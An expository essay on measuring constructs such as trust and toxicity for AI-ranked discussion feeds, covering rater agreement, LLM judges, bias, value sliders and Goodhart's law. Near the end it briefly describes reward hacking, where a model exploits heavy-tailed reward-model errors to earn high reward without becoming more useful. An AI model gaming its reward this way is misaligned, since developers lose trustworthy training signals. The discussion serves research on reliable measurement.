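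Gallie considered democracy, social justice and art to be essentially contested concepts. Such a concept is evaluative, so calling a country democratic praises it. It has several parts, such as elections, equality and participation, which people can rank differently, and its meaning can shift as circumstances change. Each side knows that others dispute its use of the word. Gallie added two conditions to separate these disputes from mere confusion over a word. All sides must trace the concept to a shared example or tradition, and their continuing argument must plausibly help to develop the concept.

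Affective polarization is not contested in this sense, because a gap between two ratings is a description, whatever people think of it. Well-being comes closer to being contested, because defining it partly means saying what makes a life go well, so the first kind of agreement can't be fully separated from the fourth.

An AI objective can't be based on the whole of an essentially contested concept such as democracy, because more research won't produce an agreed definition. Designers can instead choose one part of the concept that people on several sides recognize, such as accepting the result of an election that one's own party lost. Scholars can then agree on how to measure that part and what affects it. The objective should be named after that part, because a feed that promotes acceptance of election results doesn't promote "democracy" in every sense people care about.

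Narrowing the concept is still a choice between values. It may also do harm if Gallie was right that arguing over the concept is useful. A large platform that builds one conception of democracy into its feed could make that conception dominant without persuading anyone. It would help if designers published the alternatives they rejected and regularly reopened the choice.

### Shared politics, similar samples and habit

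Scholars might agree on a construct because they are alike. American social scientists lean to the left, and a questionnaire about biased beliefs could make conservatives look more biased by asking mostly about facts that embarrass them. Much of the evidence also comes from a few rich countries. Research on polarization, for example, is mostly American. The OECD's *Executive summary* describes new experimental questions about harmony, connection to future generations and emotional connection to nature. These are meant to make the measures more relevant globally, which suggests that the standard questions left something out.

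Researchers can partly address bias from their shared views by testing for it. They can check whether a scale works the same way for liberals and conservatives, or in Brazil and Sweden, and they can ask critics to write some of the questions. Shared views also don't always prevent unwelcome findings. Many political scientists feared that partisan hostility was eroding support for democracy, but political scientists also ran the experiments that cast doubt on the idea. Testing helps less with definitions, because no dataset will reveal that a survey should have asked about harmony if nobody thought to ask. To catch such omissions, designers need reviewers from other countries and political traditions before they collect any data.

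Scholars might also agree out of habit. One of the OECD's four criteria for choosing questions is consistency with existing practice, because changing a question interrupts long-running records. The 89% of countries that ask about life satisfaction do so partly because the OECD recommended it in 2013, not because 34 statistical offices independently reached the same conclusion.

A shared convention is useful even if it started arbitrarily, because it lets people compare results and makes it harder for researchers to pick a flattering scale. The OECD also requires evidence of reliability and validity, and it was willing to drop three established questions from its core module.

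The site's owners can check how much their result depends on the familiar wording of their trust question by asking a random half of users whether most people can be trusted, and the other half whether most strangers on the site can be trusted. If the new feed raises trust on both versions, the result doesn't depend on the familiar wording. Each half would have a margin of error about 40% wider than the full sample's, so the owners should plan to run the survey for longer.

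## Whether human raters and language-model judges apply a construct consistently

Even when scholars agree on what trust is, two people may give the same post different trust scores. Under the owners' codebook, a post scores high if its writer disagrees with someone but assumes their good faith. One rater may read "I'm sure you meant well" as sincere, while another reads it as sarcastic. A single LLM judge may interpret the same post differently when someone rewords the prompt.

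### Why percentage agreement misleads

The simplest measure of consistency is the percentage of posts that two raters label the same way, but it can mislead when one label is rare. Suppose a person reads 200 posts and finds support for violence in two of them. A language-model judge that labels every post "absent" agrees with that person on 99% of the posts but misses both posts that the person flagged.

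Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of posts on which they agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each used every label as often as before but assigned it at random. For the judge that always answers "absent", pₑ is 0.01 × 0 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.99. That equals pₒ, so kappa is 0. Now take a judge that flags two posts, one of which the person also flagged. It is also 99% accurate, but pₑ is 0.01² + 0.99² = 0.9802, and kappa is about 0.5.

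| What the judge does | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 99% | 0 |
| Flags two posts, neither of them right | 98% | −0.01 |
| Flags two posts, one of them right | 99% | 0.49 |
| Flags two posts, both of them right | 100% | 1 |

Kappa distinguishes these judges, but with only two positive posts in the sample, it changes by about 0.5 for each one a judge labels correctly. The sample is too small. The agreement figures for the two rarest variables in Jia and colleagues' codebook mean little for the same reason. The owners would have to read about 5,000 posts to find 50 positive ones at this rate.

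Teams often build a test set in which half the posts are positive. The resulting kappa can be much higher than it would be on a feed where positive posts are rare. A judge that catches 90% of positive posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others has a kappa of 0.85 on this test set. On a feed where 1% of posts are positive, the same judge has a kappa of 0.25, and only 15% of the posts it flags are positive.

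Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance.

It can handle more than two raters and missing ratings. On a scale from 1 to 5, it can also count a disagreement between 1 and 5 as worse than one between 1 and 2. For the judges in the table, it gives nearly the same values as kappa.

Correcting for chance also makes it easier to compare tasks with different numbers of categories. In *Are We Just Applying LLMs?* (2026), two people coded 88 papers on software engineering. They agreed on the general type of research for 86.4% of the papers, but on which of 22 problems the paper addressed for only 65.9%. The kappas were much closer, at 0.68 and 0.62, because two people choosing among 22 problems will rarely agree by chance.

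### Four properties that a single figure can hide

Someone who calls a judge "reliable" may mean any of four things, and each needs its own test.

| Property | How the site's owners could test it | What a good result can still hide |
|---|---|---|
| People agree with one another | Have several people score the same posts separately | A misreading or prejudice that they share |
| The model agrees with people | Compare its scores with theirs on posts that nobody used to refine the prompt | Human errors that the model reproduces |
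| The model's scores are stable | Reword the prompt, reorder the codebook and rescore old posts after every update | A bias that never changes |
| Errors fall evenly across groups | Compare wrongly scored posts by dialect, party or length of residence | Errors that affect every group equally |

Differences in a judge's error rates between groups are easy to miss because they barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose long-time residents write 9,000 posts and newcomers write 1,000, and 5% of each group's posts are hostile. The judge catches all the hostile posts, but it also wrongly flags 2% of the residents' friendly posts and 10% of the newcomers'. It is 97% accurate, with a high kappa of 0.78. Yet a newcomer's friendly post is five times as likely to be demoted as a resident's. The judge's labels also make newcomers look twice as hostile as residents (14.5% against 6.9%), although the two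 groups are equally hostile.

### How well language models follow a codebook

Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, tested whether language models follow the detailed rules in political scientists' codebooks. They used three real codebooks and four fairly small open models (7 to 12 billion parameters). The table shows the best results as F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it applies a label with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1.

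| Codebook | Categories | Always choosing the commonest category | Model with instructions only | Model trained on human-coded examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political violence in Pakistan | 12 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Protests in the United States | 8 | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| Statements in party manifestos | 142 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.38 |

The models' mistakes suggest they relied more on the categories' names than on their definitions. When Halterman and Keith replaced the names with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or attached each name to a different definition, performance fell. One model labelled an event a rally because the article contained the word, although the event clearly fitted the codebook's definition of a demonstration. Changing the order of the categories also changed the labels.

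Suppose a platform's owners define trust as the expectation that other users will deal honestly. A model might still score posts by what "trust" usually means in its training text. This can happen with any construct that has an everyday name. The owners can check for it by calling the construct "Category A" in the prompt and seeing whether the scores change.

Halterman and Keith expected newer models to surpass their results quickly, and on simpler tasks this seems to have happened. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, 165 crowd workers and 13 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, labelled the texts. Apart from one older and weaker model, the models agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers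 agreed with one another. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers considerably less often. The models also tended to disagree with one another on the texts that divided the researchers.

The comparison may slightly favor the models. The researchers did not discuss difficult cases, because the models could not have joined in, but teams that code text usually do, which tends to raise agreement among people. GPT-5.5 also helped write the codebooks, so they may suit language models unusually well, although the main findings held with original codebooks from three papers. The study is good evidence that a capable model can apply a clear yes-or-no rule about as consistently as a careful person, but it did not test a scheme like the 142 categories for manifestos.

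### Accurate labels and wrong conclusions

The owners will also want to compare groups of posts, for instance to see whether the new feed shows people less hostility than the old one. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, tested how often labels from language models lead to the wrong answer in such comparisons. They collected 37 labelling tasks from published research and had 18 models produce 13 million labels. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with the human labels and once with each model's labels. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

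Labels from the best models led to a different conclusion from the human labels about 31% of the time, and labels from the smallest models did so about half the time. GPT-4o's labels showed a difference in 26% of cases where the human labels showed none. Where the human labels did show a difference, GPT-4o's labels showed none in 32% of cases and the opposite difference in 4%. On one task, the labels were accurate, with an F1 score of 0.93, but still led to wrong conclusions half the time. A few errors can create a false difference if they fall mostly on one group, as with the newcomers on the discussion site.

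Some of these wrong conclusions are less serious than they sound. Baumann and colleagues counted a conclusion as changed if a result crossed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and a small change in the labels can move a nearby result across it. A second group of human raters would presumably have changed some conclusions too. But errors were also common far from the threshold. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

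The study also shows the risk of choosing a prompt after seeing the results. When the human labels showed no difference between two groups, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference 94% of the time. Even with only the seven best models, the figure was 70%. A platform that tried several judges and reported only the one that made its new feed look best could mislead people without falsifying anything. The owners should choose the model and prompt before they compare the feeds, or report the results from every version they tried.

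Baumann and colleagues found no relation between how well human raters agreed on a task and how often the models led to wrong conclusions. Nakamura and colleagues found that models agree with people more on tasks where people agree with one another. These findings can both be true because Nakamura and colleagues compared labels for individual texts, while Baumann and colleagues compared conclusions about groups, after removing the texts on which raters disagreed. A model can match people on most texts and still make its few mistakes in a pattern that distorts a comparison between groups.

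Models applied some constructs much better than others. The rate of wrong conclusions was as low as 5% for humour, but above 65% with some models for political ideology, factual accuracy and frames, meaning the angle from which a text presents an issue. A plausible explanation is that the signs of a joke are usually in the text, whereas checking a claim takes outside knowledge and a single tweet may not reveal its author's ideology. Fine distinctions between many categories also seem to be difficult. If the explanation is right, a judge should recognize partisan name-calling more easily than a one-sided account of the facts, both of which are in Jia and colleagues' codebook.

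### Toxicity and dialect

Automated judges have their longest record on toxicity. Sap and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that human raters in several widely used datasets tended to give higher toxicity ratings to tweets in African American English. Models trained on those ratings were up to twice as likely to label such tweets offensive as other tweets. Li and colleagues warned about this kind of shared mistake. Raters called fewer of the African American English tweets offensive when told the likely dialect, which suggests that some of the original ratings were misreadings.

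The best-known toxicity judge is Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched in 2017. It returns a score between 0 and 1 for a short text, and at its peak it handled 500 million requests a day. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied it. They found failures of several kinds:

- **Definition.** Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to drive people out of a discussion. The instructions to raters let them label a comment toxic for either reason alone.
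- **Context.** The service scored each text without knowing who wrote it or to whom, so it often flagged replies that opposed hate speech and slurs that a group had reclaimed for itself.
- **Groups and languages.** It flagged African American English too often. It gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English a score of 0.97.
- **Stability.** Jigsaw retrained the model without numbering the versions. When researchers rescored one well-known set of prompts, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%, and a ranking of 37 language models by toxicity changed.

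Jigsaw tried to correct some of this. When its early tests showed that the model scored "I am a gay man" as toxic, it published the finding and held a public competition to reduce such bias. But it didn't document who the raters were, so outsiders who measured the dialect problem couldn't tell whether it came from the raters, their instructions or the texts they saw. Hartmann and colleagues add that Perspective's faults are well known partly because Jigsaw disclosed more than its competitors, so the criticism doesn't show that other tools are better.

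Developers often used Perspective at several stages of the same project, to remove toxic text from training data, to label examples for new classifiers, and then to grade the resulting models. A model that had inherited Perspective's errors would score well on a test that contained the same errors. The site's owners would have this problem if they trained a small, cheap model on the LLM judge's scores and then used the same judge to test it.

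According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will close after December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Anyone whose objective includes a Perspective score will have to replace the judge and validate the new one. Hartmann and colleagues recommend open models with fixed versions and want researchers who use an LLM judge to publish its prompt and settings. A company that uses whichever model its supplier currently labels "latest" is as exposed to unannounced changes as Perspective's users were.

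### When raters disagree for good reasons

Nakamura and colleagues point out that when a model and a person label a post differently, either may be wrong, or the text and the rules may allow both readings. In samples they checked by hand, Halterman and Keith judged 4% to 10% of the original human labels incorrect.

Unclear rules are the easiest cause of disagreement to fix. In Nakamura and colleagues' study, clarifying a vague codebook increased agreement both among people and between people and capable models. But a team can make the rules too rigid. If it measured trust by counting the phrase "thank you", raters would agree on every score, but the scores would be nearly worthless as a measure of trust. Rules that leave room for judgement will produce some disagreement.

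The owners could learn more by asking raters to score some posts again a few weeks later. Raters who contradict their own earlier scores were probably careless or confused. If raters repeat their own scores but still differ from one another, they may hold different views. For example, a newcomer might read "Lock your bike near the station, people there will steal anything" as a kind warning, while someone who lives by the station might read it as an insult to the neighbours. Both can explain their reading without having misunderstood the codebook.

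A rater can be consistent and still be unreasonable. For example, a rater who always reads a particular dialect as aggressive will repeat the same scores. Asking raters for their reasons helps, as does checking whether their scores change when they learn more about the writer or the conversation. If a score changes, the first one was more likely a mistake.

Averaging raters' scores hides their disagreements. Four raters who all give a post 3 out of 5 produce the same average as two who give it 1 and two who give it 5. Li and colleagues note that researchers increasingly treat such variation as a sign of ambiguity and subjectivity rather than error. Hartmann and colleagues want scores for contested constructs to show how much people agree, and they want developers to record disagreements that correlate with raters' identities.

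For the trust codebook, a split among raters may correctly predict a split among readers, because the same post can affect people differently. The owners could leave such posts where the feed would otherwise have put them, or decide openly whose reading should count.

### What a random sample of expert labels can correct

When there are too many posts for experts to read, they can label a small random sample and use it to correct estimates based on a model's labels. Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced a method for this, design-based supervised learning, in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. In a simulation without this correction, the labels were 90% accurate, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time.

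Suppose the judge flags 3,000 of the site's 10,000 posts as hostile, or 30%, and experts label a random 200 of the 10,000. In that sample, the judge flags 62 posts, 20 of which are not hostile, and misses 4 hostile ones. It therefore overcounts by 16 posts in 200, or 8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 30% − 8% = 22%. The margin of error is about 4.7 points, compared with about 5.8 points if the owners used only the experts' 200 labels.

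Egami and colleagues' method does this by giving each post a new value:

new value = g + (R / π) × (Y − g).

Here g is a prediction of the expert's label, Y is the expert's label (1 for hostile and 0 for not), R is 1 if an expert read the post and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that an expert reads it. In the full method, a statistical model learns g from the judge's labels and other information about the posts. In this simplified example, g is the judge's label, and π is 200/10,000 = 0.02.

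The formula gives the right average but not a usable score for any one post. If no expert read a post, R is 0 and the new value is the judge's label, including any mistake. If an expert found that the judge wrongly flagged a post, the new value is 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02 = −49. That number makes sense only as part of an average, where it stands for about 50 posts, most of which no expert read. Egami and colleagues warn that their method is not meant for uses that require individual classifications, and ranking a feed is such a use.

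A test of the method used an older model and 100 expert labels for each of 17 labelling tasks. On toxicity, the model was right only 57% of the time, and its uncorrected labels misstated the share of toxic texts by 35 percentage points. After the correction, the average error was close to zero, and the confidence intervals contained the true share 95% of the time. But because the model's labels were so inaccurate, the corrected estimates were barely more precise than estimates from the 100 expert labels alone. The model's labels improved precision more on misinformation, where they were 78% accurate.

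Correcting a language model's labels with a sample of expert labels can leave a lot of uncertainty. Baumann and colleagues found that such corrections brought false positives down to the intended rate but raised by up to 60 percentage points the share of real differences that researchers missed. A team with few expert labels may therefore be unable to tell whether two feeds differ.

The method also assumes that the experts are right. Chew and Williams (2026) relax this assumption in *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*. Ordinary raters label a random sample, and an adjudicator decides the labels for a random part of it, usually weighted toward posts on which the raters disagreed. In their experiments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the adjudicated labels. They note that the result estimates what the adjudicator would have decided,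 which need not be an objective truth. The choice of adjudicator therefore still matters for a contested construct.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) proposes a correction that needs no expert labels. It compares several imperfect labels for each text and assumes that their errors are independent among texts with the same true label and the same recorded characteristics. This assumption is doubtful for language models trained on much the same text. Nakamura and colleagues found that different models perform poorly on the same texts, which is another reason to doubt it unless the researchers have recorded whatever makes those texts difficult.

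The owners could use a monthly sample of expert labels to monitor the feed's average trust score, or to compare the old feed with the new one. To improve the scores that decide where each post appears, they would have to improve the judge. They could clarify the codebook or train the model on expert examples. Such training raised one of Halterman and Keith's models from 0.53 to 0.82 on the Pakistan codebook. They could also run several models and send the posts they disagree on to a person. This would catch many ambiguous posts, but not those that every model gets wrong in the same way, so people should also read some posts the models agree on.

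## Whether the people affected can understand and contest the construct

Even if an LLM judge applies the trust codebook exactly as the experts would, users may still be baffled or angry when their posts drop in the feed. They may want to understand what the feed is optimizing, check how the judge scored a particular post, and have a say in whether the site uses the score at all.

A construct can be understandable, checkable or acceptable as a goal without being all three. Clicks are easy to understand, and anyone with the logs can count them, but many people dislike feeds designed to maximize them. Most users would probably accept trust as a goal, but someone who learns only that her post scored 2 out of 5 for trust can't check the score.

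Understanding an intervention can make people less willing to accept it. Participants in Jia and colleagues' first study used the mock political feed, then rated its threat to free speech, including whether the platform had tried to manipulate users or make decisions for them. Hiding high-scoring posts behind a warning increased the perceived threat by 0.72 standard deviations compared with engagement ranking. Moving the posts down or replacing them did not increase it. Replacement is arguably more restrictive, since readers can click through a warning, but participants probably noticed the warnings and not the replacements. A platform that treats a lack of complaints as acceptance will tend to prefer interventions that users cannot see.

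### A better measure can be harder to explain

Suppose the site's raters have been answering one plain question about each post: "Does the writer assume that other users are honest?" The owners replace it with ratings of eight features, which a statistical model weights to estimate the post's underlying level of trust (a latent score). If the ratings correlate 0.5 with one another, the formula for Cronbach's alpha gives a reliability of 0.5 for one rating and 0.89 for eight.

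The latent score is also much harder to dispute. A user whose post did badly on the plain question can quote it and argue that the answer should have been yes. To challenge the latent score, she would have to question eight ratings and eight weights, and the weights come from patterns in thousands of other people's posts. Equal weights would make the arithmetic easier to follow but would probably make the score less accurate.

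A written explanation might help people understand and contest how their posts are rated. Jia and colleagues prompt GPT-4 to give a reason for every rating, and a platform could show that reason to the post's author. But the model writes the reason after the rating, so the reason may justify the rating without describing how the model reached it. Authors also need someone who can change a rating when they show that it is wrong.

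### Who should choose

Platforms now make the choice whenever they set the weights in a ranking formula. They have the data to test the consequences, but also a commercial interest in the result. In their summary for Stanford HAI, Bernstein and colleagues point out that even a harmless-sounding choice can be political. For example, TikTok's goal of being a happy place could lead it to demote political posts, and it is unclear whether that would help or harm democracy.

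Experts could choose the values instead. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), by a team from universities, technology companies and the BBC, lists about 30 values, including well-being, freedom of expression and civic engagement. This makes designers less likely to overlook something, but someone still has to decide how to weigh freedom of expression against well-being, and being skilled at measuring both doesn't settle that question.

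Another possibility is a representative public process. Bernstein and colleagues suggest combining democratic participation with a bill of rights, which could stop a majority from voting away a minority's protections. They also want a way to decide when a platform should demote or amplify a post that increases partisan animosity. The discussion site could draw fifty users by lot and pay them to debate the codebook. A global platform has no obvious electorate, and Bernstein and colleagues worry about autocratic governments imposing their values on it. In the United States, the First Amendment may limit even an elected government's role. Bernstein and colleagues argue that making the values explicit is an important first step, because people can then debate them.

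The remaining option is to let each user choose, so that users don't have to agree. Two research teams have built tools for this on X.

### Nineteen sliders

Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values. The latest version of the theory has 19 values arranged in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and concern for everyone's welfare, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides, such as caring and achievement, tend to conflict. Designers of ranking algorithms can use the circle to see what they are likely to lose by promoting a given value.

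GPT-4o scored each post from 0 to 6 on every value, and users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1. The ranking used the sum

post score = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w₁₉v₁₉,

where v is the post's score on a value and w is the user's weight for it. If someone sets caring to 1, power to −0.5 and everything else to 0, a post that scores 4 for caring and 2 for power gets 4 − 1 = 3. She can see which value moved the post and by how much. The price of this simplicity is that she can't ask for caring only in political posts. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that more complex rules could capture such wishes but would be harder to interpret and govern.

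The team tested understanding by showing people two unlabelled versions of their own feed, one in X's order and one that followed the chosen values, and asking which was which. In the first experiment, with 141 people, each test used a single value that the participant held strongly, and 76.1% of answers were correct. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider were right 72.6% of the time, compared with 61.5% for those who moved more than one. Guessing would give 50%. If participants guessed whenever they couldn't tell the feeds apart, they could tell them apart in about 45% of the tests with one slider and 23% of those with several. Finer control seems to have made the result harder to recognize, although the team had not planned this comparison.

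People also recognized some values much more easily than others. In the first experiment, they identified 90% of the feeds ranked by caring but only 47% of those ranked by "interpersonal conformity", which means avoiding upsetting or harming others. The researchers consulted a cultural psychologist and gave users plainer names, such as "respect" for interpersonal conformity and "equality" for universal concern. These names are easier to understand, but they can change what people think they are choosing. For example, someone who wants more "respect" in a feed may not want less criticism of powerful people, even though such criticism can upset its targets.

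Forty-seven participants could move all 19 sliders. The weights they chose had an average correlation of 0.39 with their own answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, so what people want to read is related to what they value in life but far from identical to it. Their settings brought in more posts about the welfare of others and about independence or novelty, with smaller increases for status and tradition. The new order had almost no correlation with X's order (0.06). But a random shuffle would also have a correlation near zero, and every post had already passed X's own filter, so Jahanbakhsh and colleagues go too far when they conclude that current algorithms don't reflect the values users want to see.

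### A library of 78 values

In *Alexandria*, Kolluri, Su and colleagues (2025) gave users a much larger choice. They began with 145 values from six lists. Three lists came from general research on values and needs by Milton Rokeach, Abraham Maslow and Geert Hofstede, and the others covered recommender systems, Reddit communities and the Chinese platform Weibo. They dropped 34 values that a model could not score from a single post, including users' control over their recommender and diversity of content. To offer these, a platform has to build them into its design, because ranking individual posts will not provide them. The researchers then merged values that tended to occur in the same posts, which left 78.

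The browser extension used GPT-4o-mini to rate each value as absent, weakly present or strongly present in a post, then multiplied the ratings by the user's weights and reordered the feed within seconds. In a check of 12 values, the model's judgment of whether a value was present matched that of human raters 81% of the time.

Twelve people tried the extension in interviews, first with one of the six lists and then with the whole library. Ten preferred the library, although they always saw it second, when they had some practice. One participant noticed a lot of politics in the reordered feed, wondered which of the chosen values had caused it, changed the settings and reported a big difference. Users of an ordinary feed can hardly check and adjust it this way.

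In a larger experiment, 257 people used the extension for ten minutes, 44 of them with the full library and the rest with a single list. The table shows some of the choices made by those with the full library.

| Value | Share who used it | Average weight (−1 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wisdom | 75% | +0.33 |
| Usefulness | 75% | +0.38 |
| Helpful | 73% | +0.31 |
| Restraint | 36% | −0.25 |

Even the least popular value, "committing", attracted 32% of users. Kolluri and colleagues take this variety as evidence that people need a large library. Participants who had only one list named values they missed, and the library had counterparts for about two-thirds of those answers. It lacked others, including wealth and queerness.

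Wisdom and usefulness are not very controversial, so these choices reveal little about how users would settle a real conflict. The results also depended on which options people were shown. People who saw "equality" in a single list gave it an average weight of 0.50, while those with the full library gave it 0.07. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that the second group found more precise substitutes, such as tolerance or compassion. If so, the library worked as intended, but a platform asking users how much they care about equality could get very different answers by changing the other options.

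A large library is also hard to keep track of. Participants set weights for an average of about 38 of the 78 values in ten minutes, and nobody can easily trace a post's position through a sum of that many terms.

### Defaults and other people

Bernstein and colleagues object that very few users change default settings, but they cite no figures. Neither experiment tests the claim, because the researchers paid participants in both to use the controls, and Jahanbakhsh and colleagues required them to move at least one slider. If 5% of the discussion site's users adjusted their feeds, the owners would still be choosing for the other 95%.

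If the owners set the default to the average of a random sample of users' settings, it may suit no one. For example, if half the users want more tradition and set it to 1, while the other half set it to −1, the average is 0, and the default ignores a value that everyone has strong views about. It would be better to offer new users a few different starting points to choose from, though someone would still have to write them.

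Letting users choose their own settings also doesn't resolve how a feed affects other people. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which an AI system pursues its operator's goals, from social alignment, in which it also takes account of everyone it affects. One example is a recommendation model that succeeds in raising engagement but increases political polarization. A user who sets a feed's sliders is in a similar position to the operator. Someone who enjoys quarrels could turn "respect" down to −1 and like the result, even though insults would then reach more people and the writers whose posts disappear from the feed would have no control over the setting.

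Jahanbakhsh and colleagues suggest limiting how far any user can push a value up or down relative to the rest of the population, so that nobody can suppress it completely. Kolluri and colleagues worry that people will otherwise see only values that fit their politics. But such a limit takes back some of users' choice, and someone has to decide where to set it.

### Whether "anti-democratic attitudes" favours one party

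The choice matters most when people suspect that a construct favours one political side. Jia and colleagues' codebook for anti-democratic attitudes could raise this suspicion because, in their first study, Republicans averaged 20.5 out of 100 on support for undemocratic practices, compared with 12.7 for Democrats. A conservative might conclude that academics had defined democracy so that his party would score badly. But the two parties answered mirrored versions of the four questions behind these averages. For example, Democrats say whether Democratic governors should ignore unfavourable rulings by Republican-appointed judges, and Republicans answer the reverse. The gap alone can't show whether the questions are biased or the parties differed.

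A fair feed should not calm one party's supporters while angering the other's. Jia and colleagues found no significant difference between the parties, but this does not show that the effects were equal. Judging by the standard errors in the first study, the margin of error for a difference between the parties was at least 8 points, while downranking reduced animosity by only 5. Content warnings seemed much less effective for Republicans than for Democrats.

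Complaints about bias are often about whose posts are ranked lower, so researchers should also compare how often the judge wrongly flags harmless posts from each party's supporters and how often it misses hostile ones. Raters from both parties should label the posts for this test, or the judge may pass by reproducing one side's view. Researchers can also swap the party names in a post and see whether its score changes.

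Equal error rates would not produce equal numbers of demoted posts. Suppose each party's supporters write 1,000 posts, and the judge catches 90% of hostile posts and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Party A | Party B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts | 200 | 100 |
| Hostile posts flagged | 180 | 90 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 40 | 45 |
| Total flagged | 220 | 135 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 18% | 33% |

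Party A can complain that the judge demotes far more of its posts than Party B's, and Party B can complain that a third of its demoted posts were demoted by mistake. Both complaints are accurate, even though the judge is as likely to demote a hostile post from one party as from the other, and the same is true of harmless posts. The designers have to say in advance which kind of equality they promise.

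Supporters of each party could read the codebook and a sample of scored posts, then say whether they would accept a feed that used it. They need to see the details, because people who agree that a platform shouldn't promote political violence may still object to penalizing "emotion or exaggeration". Researchers could first hide which party each post came from, then reveal it and ask again. If support then collapses in only one party, the cause may be loyalty, but it may also be a reasonable worry about which party's posts would be penalized more.

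Endorsement can't replace the other two tests, since people may approve a codebook without knowing that the judge misclassifies their side's posts. But it can show which parts of a construct both sides accept. If Democrats and Republicans agree on demoting threats of violence but disagree about angry language, a platform could keep threats in its objective and remove angry language.

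## Which indicators keep their meaning when a system optimizes them

Suppose users accept the trust codebook and the owners of the discussion site publish it. Sellers learn that posts that assume good faith score higher, and some begin their advertisements with "I'm sure we're all honest people here." Their trust scores rise, but the sellers are no more honest.

Two laws from the 1970s describe how indicators lose their meaning when people optimize them. Charles Goodhart, a British economist writing about monetary policy, observed that any statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart's law is better known in a later paraphrase, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Campbell's law, named after the American psychologist Donald Campbell, holds that the more a society uses a number to make decisions,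 the more people will corrupt the number, and the more it will also distort the process it is meant to monitor. In one of Campbell's examples, an American school program paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught pupils the answers to specific test questions.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways that optimizing a score can break its relation to the goal. Several often occur together.

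| Mechanism | What goes wrong | Example on the discussion site |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing lucky errors | Many of the top-scoring posts are ones the judge overrated |
| Extremal | The relation between score and goal changes at extreme values | Compliments go with trust until a feed full of them makes readers suspicious |
| Causal | The designers' own action breaks the link between score and goal | Trusting users get more replies, so the site sends everyone automatic replies |
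| Adversarial | People with other goals exploit the score | Fraudulent sellers copy the wording of honest ones |

Regressional Goodhart happens with any imperfect measure, even if nobody tries to cheat. Suppose the owners pick the best of 100 posts using

score = true value + noise,

where both terms follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, so noise accounts for half of the variation in scores. If they could see the true values, the best post would on average be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. When they go by the score, they have to multiply 2.5 by the correlation between score and true value, which is 1/√2, or about 0.71. The post they pick has an average true value of about 1.8. Its score averages about 3.5, so half of its apparent advantage is luck.

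Noise of this kind makes optimization less effective but not harmful. The outcome can be very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that a few are enormous. Suppose one post in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that makes the judge add a huge random amount to the score. The table shows the average true value of the highest-scoring post.

| Posts to choose from | Perfect measure | Ordinary noise | Ordinary noise and rare huge errors |
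|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

With 10,000 posts, the winner is almost certainly one that the judge misread, and on average it is no better than a post picked at random. A team that tested the judge on a few hundred posts might never see the problem.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves more general results of this kind. If errors follow a bell curve, the correlation between score and goal among the top-scoring options shrinks very slowly as selection gets stricter. If the errors have heavier tails than the goal, the correlation can become negative, in which case further optimization does harm. For heavy-tailed cases, the paper suggests a rough limit of selecting no more strictly than the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of options, where ρ is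 the overall correlation between score and goal. At a correlation of 0.99, that limit is the top 14%. Few codebook scores correlate that closely with the goal, and a feed typically shows people a much smaller share of the available posts. But the limit is far too strict for errors that follow a bell curve, so designers need to look at the largest errors as well as the average one.

Similar mathematics applies to chatbots. Developers often penalize a model for straying too far from its original behaviour, hoping to stop it from exploiting errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail when the errors have heavy tails. Some models then earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails, so the result matters more for future rewards than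 for existing ones.

### Causes and effects of a construct

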